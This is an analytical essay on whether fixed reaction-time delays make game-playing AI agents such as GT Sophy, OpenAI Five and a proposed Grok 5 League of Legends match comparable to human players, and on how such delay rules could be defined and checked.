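Delayed observations should still slow an agent down. Fast drivers keep the car near the limit of its grip, where a small slide needs a quick correction. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) note in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* that tiny numerical differences in the game's physics stop an agent from repeating exactly the same lap. A delayed agent would correct for such differences late, so it might learn to leave itself slightly more room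 and lose a few hundredths of a second.

Vasco and colleagues trained an agent to play Gran Turismo 7 with the game waiting for each decision, so computing time caused no lag. When they then ran the agent in real time, it still set superhuman lap times. This is a small test of lag added after training, since the delay was only the time the system needed to fetch images and compute, presumably much less than a human reaction time.

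### When another car brakes early

The agent can't infer another driver's decisions from its own controls. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front unexpectedly brakes at 20 metres per second squared. If the agent behind brakes equally hard 250 ms later, the car in front is already 18 km/h slower, and the gap shrinks by 5 m for every second that both keep braking. With a delay of 30 ms, it would shrink by only 60 cm a second.

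Cars in these races are often much less than 5 m apart. A delayed agent could leave a larger gap, but passing would then be harder. It could also learn where people tend to brake early and prepare for it, as a fighting-game agent has to prepare for attacks it can't react to in time.

Even without added delay, GT Sophy had to allow for opponents braking early. Wurman and colleagues explain that a person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second before GT Sophy would. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself would not have learned to allow for this, and could hit the car in front and receive a penalty. The researchers therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

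### The races against people

Four copies of GT Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese players at two events in 2021. Each event had three races. First place scored ten points and eighth place scored one, with double points for the final race, at Sarthe.

In July, the human drivers beat GT Sophy 86–70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) explains that the agents won the first two races and led narrowly on points before the race at Sarthe. GT Sophy had qualified there with a solo lap nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans' best, but its leading car started the race about a second behind the two human leaders and didn't catch up until the last lap.

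GT Sophy had rarely trained with another car 40 to 80 m ahead, and it slowed down unnecessarily whenever there was one. When it finally passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, he attacked again and it braked, letting him back through. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once it was ahead, so it had learned little about defending its position. The agents therefore lost despite being faster on an empty track and reacting much more quickly than people.

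For the October rematch, Sony AI enlarged the network, changed the training situations and gave the agent stronger opponents to practise against. GT Sophy took the first two places in all three races and won 104–52.

GT Sophy won in October with its usual lag. The researchers told the referees that it "did not race with fabricated latency", so the win doesn't show how it would perform at human reaction speed. A delayed agent might struggle in traffic, but it might still win, because a car that is faster on its own can get in front and stay there.

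J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and one of the referees, raised this problem about the July races. He wanted to separate GT Sophy's skill at passing from the benefits of lacking human limits on reaction time, perception and control. He suggested racing people against earlier versions of the agent that lapped no faster than the human drivers.

The researchers answered that it was difficult to arrange many tests against top drivers, so they ran 100 races between two similar versions of GT Sophy and found that the agents passed each other on many parts of the track. They also showed how two agents had changed their lines to pass two people in a single corner. This persuaded Gerdes that GT Sophy had learned to pass, but none of these agents had an added delay.

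Later work does not seem to have filled the gap. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes versions of GT Sophy that drive more than 500 cars in Gran Turismo 7, as well as a new agent that races using camera images. It reports no further delay tests and mentions latency only when discussing a table-tennis robot.

### Advantages that do not depend on reactions

The drivers who lost to GT Sophy mostly talked about the paths it took through corners. Igor Fraga told the researchers that people usually give up some speed entering a corner to get a better exit. GT Sophy entered faster and still exited at least as fast. Emily Jones noticed that she braked later than the agent for the first turn, but it left the corner faster and beat her to the next one.

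Wurman and colleagues found the same pattern in Fraga's best lap at Sarthe. In most of the corners where he lost time, he first gained a little by braking later than GT Sophy, then had to take the corner more slowly. If GT Sophy's advantage had come from quick reactions, one might have expected it to brake later than Fraga.

People can learn some of this from the agent. Gallo improved by 0.285 seconds after driving against a ghost of GT Sophy, a moving image of its car that showed where it went. He may have benefited from more practice, but he was the only player in the Maggiore data who had seen the agent's lines there.

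Following such a line reliably is harder. Jones told Scientific American that she could probably drive GT Sophy's lines once but "would never attempt it in a race" (*AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo*, 2022). *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier agent's lap times had a standard deviation of 15 ms over ten laps, compared with 480 ms for a driver from the top 1 percent of players.

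Fuchs and colleagues also limited how far their agent could move the steering, throttle and brake in one frame to what they estimated a person could manage with a real wheel and pedals. This made no significant difference to its lap times.

With a delay, the agent still has an exact map and steers just as precisely. It also still benefits from practice, which for the undelayed agent at Maggiore came to more than 45,000 hours of driving, or over five years without a break. Its readings of tyre load and slip are still exact, but they arrive late, so any advantage in catching a slide should shrink.

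The delayed agents' superhuman laps therefore probably come from remaining advantages, but the delay may also have changed how they drove. If they had less time to correct a slide, they might have learned gentler lines that avoided slides. That would be a shifted advantage if those lines were also better than human ones. Comparing where the delayed and undelayed agents braked and how close they came to the edge of the track would show whether they learned gentler lines.

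## Delay rules in Dota 2 and League of Legends

Dota 2 and League of Legends are strategy games in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy each other's base. Fast reactions help a player interrupt a spell or escape an ambush. But a game can last more than half an hour, and much of the outcome depends on where the players go and when they fight together.

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019 with an average reaction delay of 217 ms. For League of Legends, there is only a proposal from November 2025, when Elon Musk offered to have his company's Grok 5 model play the best human team with reactions no faster than a person's. He did not specify how to measure that.

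### A delay that also saved computing time

When OpenAI introduced its Dota 2 agent in June 2018, the agent reacted in 80 ms on average, which OpenAI said was faster than humans (OpenAI, 2018). Before a public match that August, the company raised the reaction time to 200 ms, much closer to human level.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain how the final delay arose. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so each frame lasts 33 ms, twice as long as in Melee. The agent makes a decision every four frames. The game runs for four more frames while the agent's network computes an action, then executes it. Because neither has to wait for the other, training is much more efficient than if the game paused for each decision.

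If the agent receives frames 1 to 4 as one bundle, the network processes them during frames 5 to 8, and the game executes the chosen action on frame 9.

| Frame on which an event happens | Frames until the response | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 267 ms |
| 2 | 7 | 233 ms |
| 3 | 6 | 200 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 167 ms |

The average delay is 6.5 frames, or 217 ms. Without the four frames of computing, the average would be 2.5 frames, or 83 ms, close to the 80 ms OpenAI quoted in June 2018. The later increase may therefore have come entirely from letting the game run while the network computed.

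Fairness was only part of the reason for the delay. Berner and colleagues say they chose the frame skip both to run the game faster and to bring the agent's reactions closer to human scale. The only reason they give for the four extra frames is more efficient use of their computers, and they describe the slower reactions as a drawback.

The agent that played the world champions had trained with the delay for ten months, and the list of major changes during that time includes no change to the delay. The agent could choose which frame, within each group of four, its action took effect on. It never learned to use this option, and acting on the first frame worked better.

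Berner and colleagues compare the agent's reaction time, which is the same in every situation, with a human reaction time of 250 ms measured in the laboratory. They add that people probably take longer during a game of Dota. By their account, then, the agent still reacted faster than its opponents.

### The same delay in defeat and victory

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. An evenly matched team would win 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that the agent was better. But according to Berner and colleagues' list of major matches, it had also won its previous ten games against professional teams, going back to October 2018. An evenly matched team would win twelve games in a row about once in 4,000 attempts.

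OpenAI then let the public play the agent for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. That figure includes wins in 3,140 games that people abandoned, but the agent still won 99 percent of the rest.

OpenAI Five had lost to professionals in August 2018 with roughly the same delay. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agent won two out of three games against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. That month it also lost two of three games to Team Secret, then both of its games at The International, Dota 2's world championship. OpenAI trained the agent much longer over the following months and doubled the size of its network's memory. As with the Faynt agents in Melee, the results reversed although the delay had not changed much.

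The choice of characters also mattered. In the one game that the agent lost to the strong players in August, the audience had deliberately picked a bad line-up for it, and the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent before play began. Against OG, both teams chose from the 17 characters that the agent supported, out of 117 in the full game. The professionals therefore couldn't use most of the game's characters, which gave the agent an advantage that no reaction-time delay would affect.

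### What the delay cost

OpenAI raised the agent's reaction time to 200 ms and said it had seen no evidence that this changed how the agent played. Its explanation was that the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. It published no figures to support this. It changed other rules at the same time, including allowing a larger choice of characters, so a small effect of the delay would have been hard to notice.

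Some evidence supports OpenAI's view. The professional commentator Blitz judged the June 2018 version to be about as good as the median player at last-hitting, which means landing the final blow on a minor unit to earn gold. Last-hitting depends heavily on timing, yet an agent with an 80 ms reaction time was apparently only average at it.

OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, had a different impression of the final version. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) quotes him as saying that it could "out-reflex you over and over". One reason may be that the agent received about 16,000 values describing the game at every decision, including information that people have to click to find. If an opponent's health drops outside a player's view, the player may take seconds to notice, whereas the agent can respond within 267 ms.

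Berner and colleagues did not measure how much the delay weakened the agent's play. They varied settings such as the amount of data in each training step, how far ahead the agent values rewards and the number of characters, but always used a frame skip of four. In one experiment they added an artificial delay to the delivery of training data to the computers that update the network, which slowed learning but is unrelated to reaction time. The victory over OG therefore shows that the agent was strong with a delay, but not how much stronger it would have been without one.

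The researchers could have run a small test of the delay's effect, since they trained agents for about a week on far fewer computers for their other experiments. Four identical runs differed by about 2 points on a skill scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning 80 percent of games. If the delay had lowered skill by 8 points, a comparison with undelayed agents would probably have revealed it, at least for early training. The effect might differ for a fully trained agent or against people.

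### The Grok 5 proposal

On 25 November 2025, Musk announced on X that he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. According to Sheep Esports (2025), Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, see no better than a person with 20/20 vision, and react and click "no faster than a human". It would also have to learn the game by reading and experimenting, without access to the game's internal data. Because it would rely on a camera, Grok would lack the complete view of the game that OpenAI Five had.

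T1, the 2025 world champions, replied that they were ready and asked whether Musk was. Marc Merrill, co-founder of Riot Games, which develops the game, answered "Let's Discuss :)". T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that he believed his team could win.

Nobody had confirmed a date for the match by April 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, and there appears to be no later report of agreed terms or a match. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk predicted Grok 5 would surpass a rival model within two or three months, which suggests that Grok 5 was not yet ready. T1 may also no longer be the obvious opponent, because they lost their world championship semi-final on 9 November, according to Znews' *T1 kết thúc 3 năm thống trị Liên Minh Huyền Thoại*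 (2026).

### Which human sets the limit

News reports differ on what Musk's limit means. One Sheep Esports article says Grok would be "no faster than a human", while the other says it would be limited to average human capabilities. IBTimes Australia compares Grok with a professional player. Each version would need a numerical threshold before anyone could enforce it.

OpenAI Five shows how much the choice of limit matters, because its reaction times are known. The table applies several possible limits to it, using the human figures from the first section.

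| Possible limit | OpenAI Five | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 213 ms (adults' simple reactions, without equipment lag) | 217 ms average | Yes |
| Average of at least 219 ms (competitive Counter-Strike players' simple reactions) | 217 ms average | No, by 2 ms |
| Average of at least 231 ms (adults' simple reactions, with equipment lag) | 217 ms average | No |
| Average of at least 332 ms (the same Counter-Strike players choosing between two responses) | 217 ms average | No |
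| Never below 200 ms | 167 ms at its fastest | No, for one event in four |
| Never below 110 ms (faster responses count as false alarms) | 167 ms at its fastest | Yes |

A limit based on the fastest human reaction is especially generous to a machine, which could match it every time.

One remedy is to vary the delay as human reaction times vary, but this can put the model's commands in the wrong order. If the model moves its character and then casts a spell 50 ms later, and the rule delays the move by 300 ms and the spell by 200 ms, the spell comes first. The rule would have to keep commands in order, which would delay some of them longer than intended.

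A delay rule must also specify whether computing time counts. OpenAI Five's 217 ms includes it, because the network computes during the delay. Suppose Grok's camera and computers need 200 ms to turn an image into a command. If the rule requires a total reaction time of at least 250 ms, it adds only 50 ms. If the rule adds 250 ms to the system's own time, Grok reacts after 450 ms, much more slowly than a professional. If the system already needs 400 ms, a 250 ms minimum has no effect.

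The limit on clicking raises a similar problem. OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute in June 2018 but could make up to 450. A limit on the average over a whole game would let a model save its clicks for short bursts in important fights, so the rule would also need to limit clicks over a second or two.

### Interrupting an ability

Suppose a character in League of Legends has an ability that takes 350 ms to cast, and an opponent can cancel it with a stun that takes effect 50 ms after the command. To interrupt the ability on sight, the opponent has to give the command within 300 ms of the start of the cast.

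| Reading of the rule | Reaction time | Casts interrupted on sight |
|---|---|---|
| A competitive player's simple reaction, always the same | 219 ms | All |
| A competitive player's choice between two responses, always the same | 332 ms | None |
| The same choice, varying around its average with a standard deviation of 80 ms | 332 ms on average | About 34% |
| A simple reaction plus 100 ms of computing time | 319 ms | None |

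The 113 ms difference between the two readings determines whether the model or its opponent controls the space between them. Under the first reading, the model can wait with its stun ready, so the opponent can never complete the ability within the stun's range and has to keep away. Under the second, the model has to stun before the cast begins and wastes the stun if it guesses wrong, so it may prefer to keep away itself.

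The first reading matches human performance when a player expects one ability from one opponent. The second matches it in a fight among ten characters, where the player also has to decide whether to save the stun for someone else. The third is more realistic for such a fight because it lets reaction times vary.

A team of five players also has to decide who uses their stun. People may need to call this out, and two of them may waste their stuns on the same enemy spell. In OpenAI Five, five copies of one network controlled the five characters. The copies received nearly identical information, and the final version also combined some of it across them at every decision. Limiting each player's reaction time does not slow this kind of coordination. Musk's reported conditions do not cover whether Grok would control all five characters or how the five would communicate.

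### Checking that the model obeys

Watching the match would not be enough to check Grok's reaction time. If Grok interrupts a cast after 120 ms, it may have broken the delay rule, or it may have predicted the cast and given the command before the cast began.

A test before the match could measure how long the model takes to click after a signal, with the signals shown at random times to rule out guessing. If its times varied as much as a typical person's do in a simple test, with a standard deviation of 40 ms, 100 trials would determine its average to within about 8 ms. Measuring how quickly it chooses between several responses would require separate trials. Even then, the model might react faster in the match than in the test.

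Riot or an independent referee could instead run a device that delays every command by a fixed time. No reaction could be faster than that, however the model worked, and xAI would not have to reveal anything about the model. But the device can't match a command to the image that prompted it, so its delay is always added to the model's computing time. To avoid slowing Grok too much, the referee could measure the shortest time the whole system needs and subtract it from the delay. The fastest reactions would then take exactly the minimum allowed time, and decisions that needed more computing would take longer.

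## What the cases share and where they differ

The table covers the agents that played with a delay of roughly human length. Scores list the agent's wins first.

| Game | Delay | Present in training? | Opponents | Result | Undelayed control? | Skills measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III | 267 ms observation delay | Yes | People of several skill levels | People won 12 to 30% of games | No matched one | Partly, by counting tags and flag actions |
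| Super Smash Bros. Melee | 200 or 233 ms action delay | Yes | One top professional | 5–10 with prediction, 0–6 without | Only against the built-in opponent | No |
| Footsies | 200 ms action delay | Yes | Scripted programs | Beat the control's record against a motionless opponent, not against a random one | Yes | No |
| Blade & Soul | 230 ms action delay on average | Not stated | Five professionals | 21–13 | No | No |
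| Gran Turismo Sport | 100, 200 or 250 ms observation delay | Yes | None, only the clock | Superhuman lap times | Yes, but the delayed agents' times are unpublished | No |
| Dota 2 | 217 ms on average, from frame skip and computing time | Yes | The reigning world champions | 2–0 | No | No |

The size of the delay can't explain why the Melee agents lost while most of the others did well. Including the wait for the next decision, the average delay was 208 or 242 ms for the Melee agents and 292 ms for the more successful Quake III agents.

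### How predictable the next quarter-second is

A delay does little harm if the agent can work out what has happened since its last observation. Firoiu and colleagues built on work by Walsh and colleagues, who found that simulating forward through the delay is practical when the world is only "mildly stochastic", meaning that an action in a given state nearly always has the same result. Walsh's group tested this on mazes, simple grids and a car climbing a hill, none of which has an opponent.

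A Gran Turismo time trial is predictable, and the agents there stayed superhuman even with a 250 ms delay. Melee is hard to predict because the opponent can change plans at any moment. But opponents in Quake III and Dota 2 can do the same, and the agents won in those games. Predictability therefore explains the racing result better than it explains the difference between Melee and the other two games.

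Surprises also have to be frequent to do much damage. If an opponent makes a choice that changes the agent's best action once every *T* seconds on average, at random moments, the chance that this has happened within a delay of *d* seconds is:

1 − e^(−*d*/*T*)

Here e is about 2.718. With a quarter-second delay and one such choice a second, the agent acts on misleading information 22 percent of the time. With one such choice every ten seconds, it does so 2.5 percent of the time. Nobody has measured these rates, but a fighting game is presumably closer to one choice a second, and the quieter stretches of a Dota 2 match to one every ten seconds.

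### How much depends on quick exchanges

Even frequent surprises matter little if an agent can win without reacting to them quickly. A time trial has no exchanges with an opponent. In Dota 2, exchanges decide individual fights, but a team can also win by choosing better fights and collecting more gold over half an hour. A Quake III agent scores by carrying flags, sometimes without meeting anyone. In Melee, almost everything that counts happens within reach of the opponent. The results roughly follow this order, with delay hurting least in time trials and most in Melee.

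Fast reactions also seem to help agents more in Melee than in Quake III, so a delay probably hurts them more in Melee. Firoiu and colleagues mention a hand-written, rule-based Melee program that plays almost perfectly against people in a limited setting where it can fully use its unlimited reaction speed. In Quake III, simpler learning agents that acted as often as DeepMind's best ones never reached the level of strong human players.

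Blade & Soul fits this pattern less well. Its duels are almost all fighting, yet the delayed agents won 21 of 34 games. The aggressive agent won 11 of its 12, though, and the other two styles won 10 of 22, which is hard to distinguish from the predicting Melee agents' 5 of 15. Blade & Soul also has exchanges in which both sides must guess, however fast they are, so a delay may hurt agents less in this game than its genre suggests.

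Calling Melee a game of reactions partly because the slowed agents lost risks circular reasoning. Tests on people could provide an independent measure. Researchers could pair evenly matched players, add 100 ms of lag to one player's controller, let that player practise with it, and see how far their win rate falls. Repeating this in each game would rank the games by how much they reward reactions.

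### How well training prepared the agent

At least five of the six sets of agents trained with their delay, so training with a delay can't explain the split by itself, but how well that training worked could. The best evidence comes from comparisons within one game, because the rules stay the same. Melee agents that predicted the whole delay clearly beat those that didn't. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the world champions in 2019 with roughly the same delay.

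A driving experiment outside games helps to separate the effect of training from that of predictability. *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance of End-to-End Self-Driving* describes steering models that learned from recorded laps of about eight seconds each. In its tests, the ordinary model could still drive at the recorded speed with a computing delay of 24 or 49 ms, but not with 74 ms or more.

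The researchers then trained other models to match each image with the steering command recorded slightly later, in steps of 50 ms, so that the command should suit the moment when it takes effect. Most of these models coped better with delay, though the one trained on commands from 200 ms ahead did not. Laps of a track are fairly predictable, yet the model trained without this shift failed at less than a third of the delay that the Gran Turismo agents handled, so predictability evidently helps only an agent that has learned to use it.

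The Gran Turismo agents showed that an agent doesn't necessarily need a special component for this. The Melee agents had one and still lost to the professional, but they had a harder prediction to make and much less time to learn it, training for three to ten days compared with ten months for OpenAI Five.

### What the table cannot separate

Six games are too few to separate these explanations, especially as two of them overlap in the Melee agents, which played the game that depends most on quick exchanges and had some of the shortest training. A larger computing budget might have changed their result. Jaderberg and colleagues trained their undelayed Quake III population with 1,920 processes, each continually playing capture the flag. The experiments also span 2018 to 2026, and training methods improved over that period.

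The human standard varies just as much. Professor Pro ranked 41st in the world at Melee. In the 2018 Quake III tournament, the "strong" players were the top eight of forty people with experience of first-person games. The 2019 post on the delayed agents doesn't say how its strong players were chosen. The Melee agents might have beaten keen amateurs, and a professional capture-the-flag team might have beaten the Quake III agents. In Gran Turismo, the standard was a lap time, so no opponent could adapt to the agent or look for its weaknesses.

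How much a game depends on quick exchanges probably best explains the differences between games, because it accounts for the good results in Quake III and Dota 2 despite their unpredictable opponents. But the evidence that training matters is firmer, since it comes from comparisons within one game. Training can achieve less when opponents are unpredictable, because practice cannot reveal a choice that an opponent has yet to make. An informative experiment would be to train a delayed Melee agent on the scale of OpenAI Five and have it play a top professional. A convincing win would suggest that the 2018 agents lost mainly because of their training.

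### The case that the advantage shifts

Training rewards an agent for whatever wins. Reacting to an opponent wins less often under a delay, so the agent should spend more of its training on predicting the opponent, taking the initiative or pursuing objectives.

In *FootsiesGym*, the agents trained with a 200 ms delay learned to attack an opponent that stood still, but the control trained without a delay did not.

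The other games offer weaker support. The Melee agents had to learn to anticipate, the delayed Quake III agents led people in flag actions but not in tags, and the Blade & Soul agent that attacked most was the most successful.

### The case that the advantage merely remains

The undelayed agents already had most of these strengths. In Quake III they captured far more flags than people, and in Gran Turismo they set superhuman lap times. OpenAI noticed no change in its Dota 2 agent's play after slowing its reactions.

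An agent's style can also change during training when it has no reaction-time delay. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their undelayed Quake III agents often followed teammates midway through training, then largely stopped. Toward the end, the agents defended their home base more often again. Anyone comparing a delayed agent with an undelayed one at a different stage of training could mistake such a change for an effect of the delay.

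An agent can also come to rely more on a skill without getting better at it. Suppose an agent is 500 Elo points ahead of its human opponents, with 300 points from fast reactions and 200 from navigation, although real skills don't add up so neatly. A delay that removes the 300 points leaves the agent winning about 76 percent of its games. Navigation now accounts for its entire lead instead of 40 percent of it, but the agent navigates no better than before. To an observer, this would look very much like a shift from reactions to navigation.

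### Which case each game supports

An agent's advantage has shifted to another skill under delay only if the delayed agent is better at that skill than both an undelayed control and human players. None of the games provides evidence for both comparisons.

Footsies passes the first test, at least for the agents' willingness to attack a motionless opponent, but no matches between those agents and people have been published. In Quake III, the delayed agents' lead in flag actions was probably at least partly an advantage that survived the delay, but without a matched control nobody can tell whether the delay also increased the lead.

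Gran Turismo provides the clearest evidence that a superhuman advantage survives a delay. The undelayed agents were already superhuman on the same track, and Wurman and colleagues report no sign that a delay improved any part of their driving. Dota 2 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because it relies on OpenAI's impression rather than a measurement.

The Melee results against people support neither case, because the delayed agents had no overall advantage over Professor Pro to classify. Blade & Soul is undecided because NCSOFT produced the aggressive style by changing the rewards and doesn't say whether the agents trained with the delay.

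The evidence better supports the view that a delay usually leaves existing advantages in place than the view that it creates new ones. This is partly because a remaining advantage is easier to demonstrate. If agents are strong both with and without a delay, it is plausible that the advantage remained, but showing that a delay created new advantages requires measurements of particular skills that almost nobody has made.

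DeepMind already had methods for comparing how agents and people play. Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second pieces, sorted these into 32 types of behaviour, such as waiting in the opposing base, and counted how often agents and people showed each type. Human play was most similar to that of agents that had trained for 200,000 games, less than halfway through their training. Applying the same method to delayed agents and matched agents without the delay would show which behaviours the delay made more common. It would also test whether human limits lead to strategies people can relate to, as Firoiu and colleagues hoped.

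Another of DeepMind's methods could measure anticipation. The researchers tried to read 200 yes-or-no facts about the game's past, present and near future from the activity in an agent's network. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, they scored 91 percent, compared with 70 percent for a simpler agent and 50 percent for guessing. The same method could be used to try to read the state of the game 267 ms after the latest picture each agent had received. If this worked better for delayed agents than for their control, the delay would have improved their anticipation. Comparing the agents with people would need a different test, such as briefly hiding an opponent and asking both to aim at where the opponent should be.

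### What a delay leaves untouched

The seven dimensions of fairness that Canaan and colleagues propose help to sort the advantages that no delay removes.

| Dimension | Effect of a delay | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what each side perceives | An observation delay makes information older but no less exact | Footsies agents receive the exact number of frames left in an opponent's move |
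| Output: how each side acts | The first response comes later | Agents can still steer more consistently or act more often than people |
| Experience: how much each side has practised | None | Undelayed Quake III agents played about 450,000 games each, while people in the 2018 tournament had two warm-up games against bots |
| Knowledge: what others have compiled for each side | None | Slippi-AI agents start from a large record of human Melee matches |
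| Compute: how much processing each side can do | An action delay can give the agent time to compute | OpenAI Five's network worked while the game ran on |
| Psychology: how emotion and fatigue affect play | None | The aggressive Blade & Soul agent never needed a break |
| Common sense: what each side knows from outside the game | None | People understand instructions and recognise familiar objects without training |

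Some of these inequalities favour people. They usually have more common sense, and the Quake III players had a sharper picture and finer controls. Researchers can also match agents to people on only part of a dimension. In Footsies, an agent can't see how long its opponent has been charging a special attack, just as a person can't see the opponent's fingers. But the agent still gets exact figures for everything a person would have to judge by eye.

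The amount of compute an agent uses depends on whether training is counted. During the 2018 tournament, the Quake III agents ran on the same desktop computers that the human players used, so they did only a modest amount of processing during a match, and nearly all of their computation had taken place in training. Canaan and colleagues point out that comparing an agent with a human brain would give different results for power consumption, number of neurons and monetary cost.

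They also note that people are inconsistent about what they consider unfair. Human sport regulates bodies, with rules such as weight classes and bans on performance-enhancing drugs, but treats practice, knowledge and calm under pressure as part of a player's skill. When a machine has more of these, the same people may call it cheating. By the usual standards of human sport, then, a delay targets the right kind of inequality, because it limits a physical advantage. The Quake III agents' years of practice would count as merit in a person, although no person could fit that much practice into the time the agents took.

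### Whether a fully fair contest is possible

Canaan and colleagues argue that it isn't, because attempts to equalise the two sides lead to absurd results whichever side they change. For example, if a chess program can consult stored openings and try out moves in its memory, the human should arguably have reference books and spare boards. But there is no obvious place to stop adding such help, and eventually the human could use the program itself, so that the match would be between two copies of the same algorithm.

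Restricting the machine leads to a similar problem. The organisers could ban stored openings, then searching ahead, then anything else that looks like mere calculation. Every program follows instructions, so this reasoning would rule out every method, and no victory could count as mastery.

The argument is persuasive against the claim that winning a game proves human-level intelligence, but it matters much less for a narrower question, such as whether an agent wins only because it reacts faster. Researchers can answer that question by comparing the delayed agent with an undelayed one that plays comparable people, even if the agent has had more practice and perceives the game better than they do. The answer would apply only to an agent with those other advantages, since a delay might hurt a less precise agent more.

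Most of the published contests don't meet even this requirement. Matches played by AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, show how a partly matched contest can fail to isolate the cause of a result. According to Canaan and colleagues, AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa behind closed doors while it could see every visible part of the map at once. After DeepMind made it move a camera around the map as people do, it lost to him in a live match. The camera may have caused the defeat, but MaNa had also played the agent before, and a single match can't separate the two effects.

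### Is a constant delay too easy?

One objection to all these experiments is that a fixed delay is easier to handle than human reaction time, which varies between attempts and grows with the number of options. With a fixed delay, the agent can learn exactly how far ahead to predict. Firoiu and colleagues consider a constant delay a reasonable stand-in for human reaction time, but they add that a model that handles a varying delay in real time would probably be hard to build.

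The objection is sound for responses to surprises. Agents whose average reaction time matches a human's still benefit from reacting more consistently, so the agents that won at Quake III and Dota 2 did not play under fully human conditions. The objection doesn't explain the Melee agents' defeat, because they lost with the easier kind of delay.

For planned actions, though, a randomly varying delay could be harsher than human reaction time. One person's simple reactions typically vary by 40 ms, and a car at 250 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. If the delay on each braking command varied randomly by that much, the agent would often miss its braking point by several metres. Human drivers plan their braking, so the variation in their reaction time has little effect on it, although their timing isn't perfect either.

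Some crude ways of adding variation also work badly. With sticky actions, a method used in Atari research, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Canaan and colleagues suggest that this also prevents inhuman reaction speeds, but the average delay can be very short. If the game repeats the old action with probability *p* on each frame, the average wait is *p*/(1 − *p*) frames. With *p* = 1/4, that is a third of a frame, or 6 ms.

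Reaching an average of 15 frames would require *p* = 15/16. The agent would then respond without any delay one time in 16 and wait at least half a second about 14 percent of the time, which is more variation than any person's simple reactions show. A better test would draw delays from measured human reaction times, use longer ones when the agent has to choose between several responses, and time planned actions more steadily. Telling planned actions from reactions would be difficult, because the game receives only the command.

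### Is anticipation a legitimate skill?

Another objection concerns what counts as an advantage. Firoiu and colleagues got the idea for their predictive model from the way people anticipate. On this view, an agent that learns to anticipate has become more like a human player, and it would be wrong to hold the skill against it, even if the researchers' claim that the model can "undo" the delay might make prediction sound like a loophole.

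Anticipation is legitimate, and banning it would make the contest less equal. Reaction tests use signals that people can't time in advance, so a figure of 250 ms measures reaction without anticipation. In a game, people can also anticipate, so an agent with the same delay and no ability to predict would be slower than the human it was supposed to match.

An agent that learns under a delay to anticipate better than people do has a shifted advantage, even though the skill is legitimate. A tennis player who reads serves unusually well likewise has an advantage over one who doesn't. "Shifted" refers to where the advantage came from and doesn't imply cheating.

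The Melee agents read exact positions and speeds from the game's memory, while a person has to estimate them from the screen. Some of an agent's apparent skill at anticipating a character's path might therefore come from this advantage in perception. Giving the agent positions with errors as large as a person's would show how much of the skill remained.

Predicting how a character will fall is also different from predicting an opponent's plans. The 2018 Melee model predicted falling characters but largely ignored the opponent's plans. People are often good at predicting those plans, especially against an agent that no longer learns, as the Quake III testers showed. Canaan and colleagues note that one team also beat the public version of OpenAI's Dota 2 agent ten times in a row.
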